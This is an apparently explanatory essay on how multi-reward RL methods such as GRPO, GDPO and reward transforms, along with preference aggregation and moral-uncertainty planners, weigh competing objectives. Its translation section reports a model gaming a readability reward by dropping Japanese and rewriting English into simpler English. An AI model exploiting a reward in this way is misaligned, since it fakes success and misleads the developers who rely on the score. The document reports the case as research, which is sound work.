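Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response $j$ gets a total reward $R_j$, which is the sum of its separate rewards. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A reward that gives every response in the group the same score has no effect, even if that score is a million, because subtracting the mean removes it. A reward's effect depends on how much its scores vary between responses.

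Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how much. With a large group, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$, $\sigma$ is that of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation with the total is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training.

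A reward may vary a lot for reasons unrelated to its importance. In one simulation, an agent chose among 50 actions and received three rewards. All three were based on the same underlying value, with random noise added at standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, although the first was by far the least informative.

They also trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one printed example, it rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and received a readability score of 0.99.

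Hand-written rewards can go wrong in the same way. Dubey and colleagues used a driving task in which a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue elderly women trapped in traffic. One version of the reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for each step without a lane change. The agent prioritized rescues, which led to many more collisions and lane changes, even though nobody had decided that a rescue was worth a crash.

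### Rewards that level off

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang and colleagues proposed changing the shape of each reward before adding it to the others. If $r_i(y)$ is the score that reward $i$ gives to response $y$, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference score that counts as good enough, the total becomes

$$-\sum_i \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}})}\Big)$$

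Each term is close to zero when a response is well above the reference, so further improvement adds almost nothing. Each point lost below the reference lowers the total by nearly a full point.

Suppose one response scores 10 points above the reference for helpfulness and 3 below it for harmlessness, while another scores 2 above it on both. With a plain sum, the first response ranks higher, by 7 to 4. After the transformation, the sums are about −3.05 for the first and −0.25 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Under the standard model of pairwise preferences, each transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on that reward. If those probabilities are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that it beats the reference on every reward.

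The transformation limits gains but not losses. If the firefighting robot used it with a reference of zero and then applied the original credences, the left room would score about −101.3 and the right room −12.1. Deontology would still determine the choice, because its scores are far below the reference. A developer may want losses to remain unlimited in a reward for avoiding serious harm, but the transformation offers no protection from an unlikely specification that scores ordinary choices as disasters.

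### Normalising each reward first

Another fix is to give every reward the same spread before adding them. The advantage of response $j$ is then

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $i$ within the group, and $w_i$ is its weight. This is variance normalisation within a single decision, with the responses as the options. Ichihara and colleagues use it with equal weights. They prove that a positive affine transformation of a reward no longer changes how the method ranks the responses. Two unrelated rewards each have a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales.

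Liu and colleagues arrived at almost the same formula from a different problem. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. Under GRPO, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. A response that earns both points therefore gets the same advantage as one that earns only one. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the better response gets a total of 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the training signal larger.

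In the translation experiments, a language model judged each trained model's translations against those of the model before training. The table gives the percentage of English-to-Japanese comparisons that the trained model won.

| Model | GRPO | Each reward normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 68.8% |

Llama's GRPO version was worse than the untrained model because its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, even though its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90. With normalisation, both scores rose slightly. Qwen's result is harder to interpret because its accuracy score stayed at 0.67 and its readability score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The judge was probably responding to something that neither reward measured.

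Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on software tool use, mathematics and coding. On tool use, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and followed the required format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation distinguishes some of the cases that standard GRPO treats as the same, but the model trained this way never learned the format.

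GDPO did not outperform GRPO in every comparison. On several mathematics tests it shortened answers more but was slightly less accurate. With three rewards for coding, the two methods were about equally accurate, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. Other researchers have since used it for different purposes. *Decomposer* (2026) uses it in training a model to turn musical scores into programs, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a model that searches for information before answering. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since its first version, lists it among methods for normalising several rewards. All this evidence concerns research models on tasks with measurable answers, not moral disagreement in a widely used assistant.

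### When the weights don't set the priorities

Even after normalisation, a weight may not have the effect its designer intended. In the mathematics experiments, the models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The length limit was much easier to learn to meet. The smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell.

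Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for a larger model. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. A developer who chose 0.5 because they thought length mattered half as much as correctness would have had almost the same model as one who thought the two mattered equally.

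Normalising each reward separately can make this problem worse when failures are rare. Suppose a model writes 16 responses, of which eight are correct, and only one, a correct one, is too long. Because that failure is so rare, the response's length score is 3.75 standard deviations below average. Its correctness score is 0.97 above average, so its total is −2.78. Each wrong response gets −0.97 for correctness and 0.25 for length, a total of −0.72. Training therefore discourages the long correct response almost four times as strongly as each wrong one. If the raw rewards had been added instead, the long correct response would have tied with the wrong ones.

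Giving the length reward only to correct answers is a more reliable way to put correctness first. In the same example, the long correct response then scores about 0.1 and the wrong ones about −1.8. The next table shows how this changed a 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

| Training | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
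| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this change, smaller adjustments to the weight also had more predictable effects. However, the method works only if the developer knows which reward should come first. A developer can reasonably rank correctness and length, but credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two moral theories don't determine which theory should come first.

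### Annotators who disagree

Many rewards come from people who compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. The usual training method assumes that a single reward function $r$ explains all their choices, and that a person picks response $a$ over response $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If annotators want different things and the model has no information about who made each choice, it can only fit the percentage of all annotators who prefer one response to another. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the learned reward then ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many other options voters rank below it, on average.

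The reason is fairly simple. Suppose the training data compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting reward function must predict the right average success rate for each response, so that

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} \text{share of annotators who prefer } a \text{ to } b$$

The right side is the Borda count of $a$. The left side increases with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count gets a higher reward.

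This rule weights each view by the share of annotators who hold it and takes no account of how much they care. For example, suppose a user asks about a common painkiller. Most people slightly prefer a brief answer, but a tenth of them have a condition that makes a warning vital:

| Annotators | Brief answer | Answer with warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 0 | 50 |
| Weighted sum | 9.0 | 13.1 |

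The weighted sum favours the warning. But if all the annotators choose the answer they prefer, the brief answer wins 90% of the comparisons and gets a learned reward about 2.2 points higher. Raising the minority's 50 to 50,000 would not change this result. If 99 of the firefighting robot's stakeholders preferred the left room and one preferred the right, a robot trained on such comparisons would go left whatever the stakes.

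Real annotators are less consistent, and their mistakes reveal a little about how strong their preferences are. If people choose according to the formula above, with the table's scores as rewards, those in the majority pick the brief answer only 73% of the time, because the difference hardly matters to them. The minority almost never picks it. The brief answer still wins about 66% of all comparisons. Stronger preferences in the minority would barely change this, since they already pick the warning almost every time. The warning could win only if the majority picked the brief answer less than about 56% of the time.

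The Borda count also depends on which other responses the annotators see. Suppose 60% of them prefer the brief answer to the warning, and 40% prefer the warning. The developer then adds a rambling answer, which the majority ranks last and the minority ranks between the other two. On average, the brief answer now beats 1.2 other responses and the warning beats 1.4, so the warning gets the higher reward. A response that nobody ranks first has reversed the result, as the gas valve did for the robot.

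Siththaranjan and colleagues suggested predicting a range of scores for each response instead of one number, so that the developer could use a wide range to spot a hidden disagreement. The developer would still have to decide what to do about it.

### Programs that weigh moral theories

A few systems represent the competing moral views explicitly. In the system that Dubey and colleagues built, each of the five ethical perspectives gives a probability that each action is best. If a choice between two actions is trivial under one perspective and grave under another, both can still give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the method can't distinguish them.

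The rule for combining these answers reinforces agreement. If all five perspectives gave 0.6 to one action and 0.4 to another, multiplying their answers together and rescaling would give about 0.88 and 0.12. That would make sense if the answers were independent, but they all come from the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, and may share its mistakes.

Dubey and colleagues also tried a majority vote, the highest score from any perspective, and the average score. Their own rule did best on most of the secondary goals but not on keeping to one lane. In the task with crying and sleeping babies, taking the highest score gave the results closest to those of their rule. When they asked the model simply to be a moral agent, without naming any perspectives, it woke more of the sleeping babies and comforted fewer of the crying ones than under any of the five perspectives. These differences come from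 two toy tasks, with 50 runs for each comparison, so the rule that works best there may not work best elsewhere.

Kolker and colleagues rank the theories instead of giving them credences. Under a given theory, a plan's possible outcome justifies regret if another plan both had a better outcome and could have been expected to do better. Their planner adds up the probabilities of such outcomes across theories and chooses the plan with the lowest total. If a higher-ranked theory favours the chosen plan, objections from lower-ranked theories don't count.

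This comparison uses only the order of a theory's scores, so multiplying them all by 1,000 changes nothing. But ranking the theories can't express a credence of 0.01. Suppose the firefighting robot treats its two theories as equals. Going left is certain to justify regret under deontology, for a total of 1. Going right justifies regret under utilitarianism only if the four people are at home, for a total of 0.5, so the robot goes right. If its designer ranks utilitarianism first, the deontological objection no longer counts and the robot goes left, whether the credence in deontology is 0.01 or 0.49.

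The researchers tested the planner on a longer version of the case of Hal, who could steal Carla's insulin. In this version, Hal has to survive for 200 minutes, and the planner reconsiders every ten. When Hal's welfare and Carla's had equal rank, he took the insulin, with a total of 0.109. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank raised the total to 0.237, but he still took it, whereas an infinite penalty in a weighted sum would have stopped him. When Carla's welfare ranked first, he had to wait at home, because any risk to her outweighed any benefit to him. Replacing the ban with a rule that allows stealing with compensation gave a total of 0.147, but that run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Each of these runs took less than a tenth of a second, but the researchers recommend the planner only for small problems, because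 the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

Szabo and Modgil keep the weighted sum and change the credences. When their hospital robot chooses between the insulin and the patient, it starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the insulin room, where the utilitarian score depends on a doubtful forecast, the robot multiplies utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 and rescales, which gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. A more cautious version caps utilitarianism's credence at 0.1 before rescaling, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the patient's room stay at 0.6 and 0.4. They suggest adjusting credences for limited computing power, uncertain consequences, situations that a rule's authors never foresaw, and acts that go beyond what duty requires.

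With the cautious version, utilitarianism scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, while deontology scores them 0 and 3. The totals are 0.2 and 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. But the zero point now matters because the credences differ between rooms. Adding 10 to both of deontology's scores doesn't change which room it favors or by how much, yet the totals become 8.2 and 5.2, and the robot saves the insulin.

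In Szabo and Modgil's example, the same feature leads the robot to choose against every theory. One form of utilitarianism scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0. A second, which has a rule about saving lives, scores them 4 and 3, so both theories prefer the insulin room. The robot trusts the second theory much more for the patient's room, where a simple rule applies. Its credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room. The weighted totals are 2.2 for the insulin room and about 2.61 for the patient's room, so the robot chooses the patient's room. Szabo and Modgil defend this as a reasonable response to unreliable calculations. A critic could answer that doubt about a score justifies widening its range of possible values, not replacing it with another theory's score.

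They leave open whether such adjustments make domination better or worse, but the adjustments can make it worse. In the original hallway, the robot goes right if its credence in deontology is at least about 0.011%. At 0.01%, it goes left. If it then discounts utilitarianism by a factor of ten for the left room, where it can't see whether anyone is inside, its credence in deontology for that room rises to about 0.1%. The left room's total drops from about −2 to −11, the right room's stays at −2.1, and the robot goes right. The paper contains worked examples and proofs but no experiments, so nobody knows how often this would happen in practice.

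### What language models do with moral uncertainty

Someone who asks a language model a moral question usually supplies no credences or scores. Some researchers train a model to reason within one moral framework at a time. *MoralReason* (2025) adds utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning to 680 ambiguous scenarios, and uses GRPO to reward both the decision and the reasoning behind it. Both rewards are based on the framework the model is supposed to apply, so the training teaches it to follow a theory but not to choose between theories.

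*MET* (2026) includes a prompt that lets the model choose its method. For moral uncertainty, the options include following the most defensible framework, comparing several frameworks without reducing them to one measure, choosing the answer most likely to be right, maximising expected value, and choosing the least harmful outcome. The firefighting robot would go left if it chose the answer most likely to be right, and right if it maximised expected value across its theories. A model that picks a different method for each situation could therefore reverse its decision without changing its moral beliefs.

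Language models also seem less inclined than people to leave a hard case to chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between patients who needed a transplant, with the option of tossing a coin. The models chose the coin toss far less often than human respondents did. They may still have been morally uncertain, because an agent that maximises a weighted sum also makes a definite choice unless the totals are equal. But a reader couldn't tell from the answer that the decision had been close.

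Developers' published instructions for their assistants deal more with attitudes towards moral uncertainty than with calculations. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to keep calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework, but gives no formula for combining them. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and to treat a conclusion that conflicts seriously with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This guidance would count against an argument from tiny credences and enormous stakes, even if each step seemed valid. The constitution also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, which rule out actions before any weighing begins.

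OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by the authority of their source, which settles conflicts between a developer and a user but not between two moral theories. Neither document assigns credences to moral theories or explains how to compare what is at stake under each.
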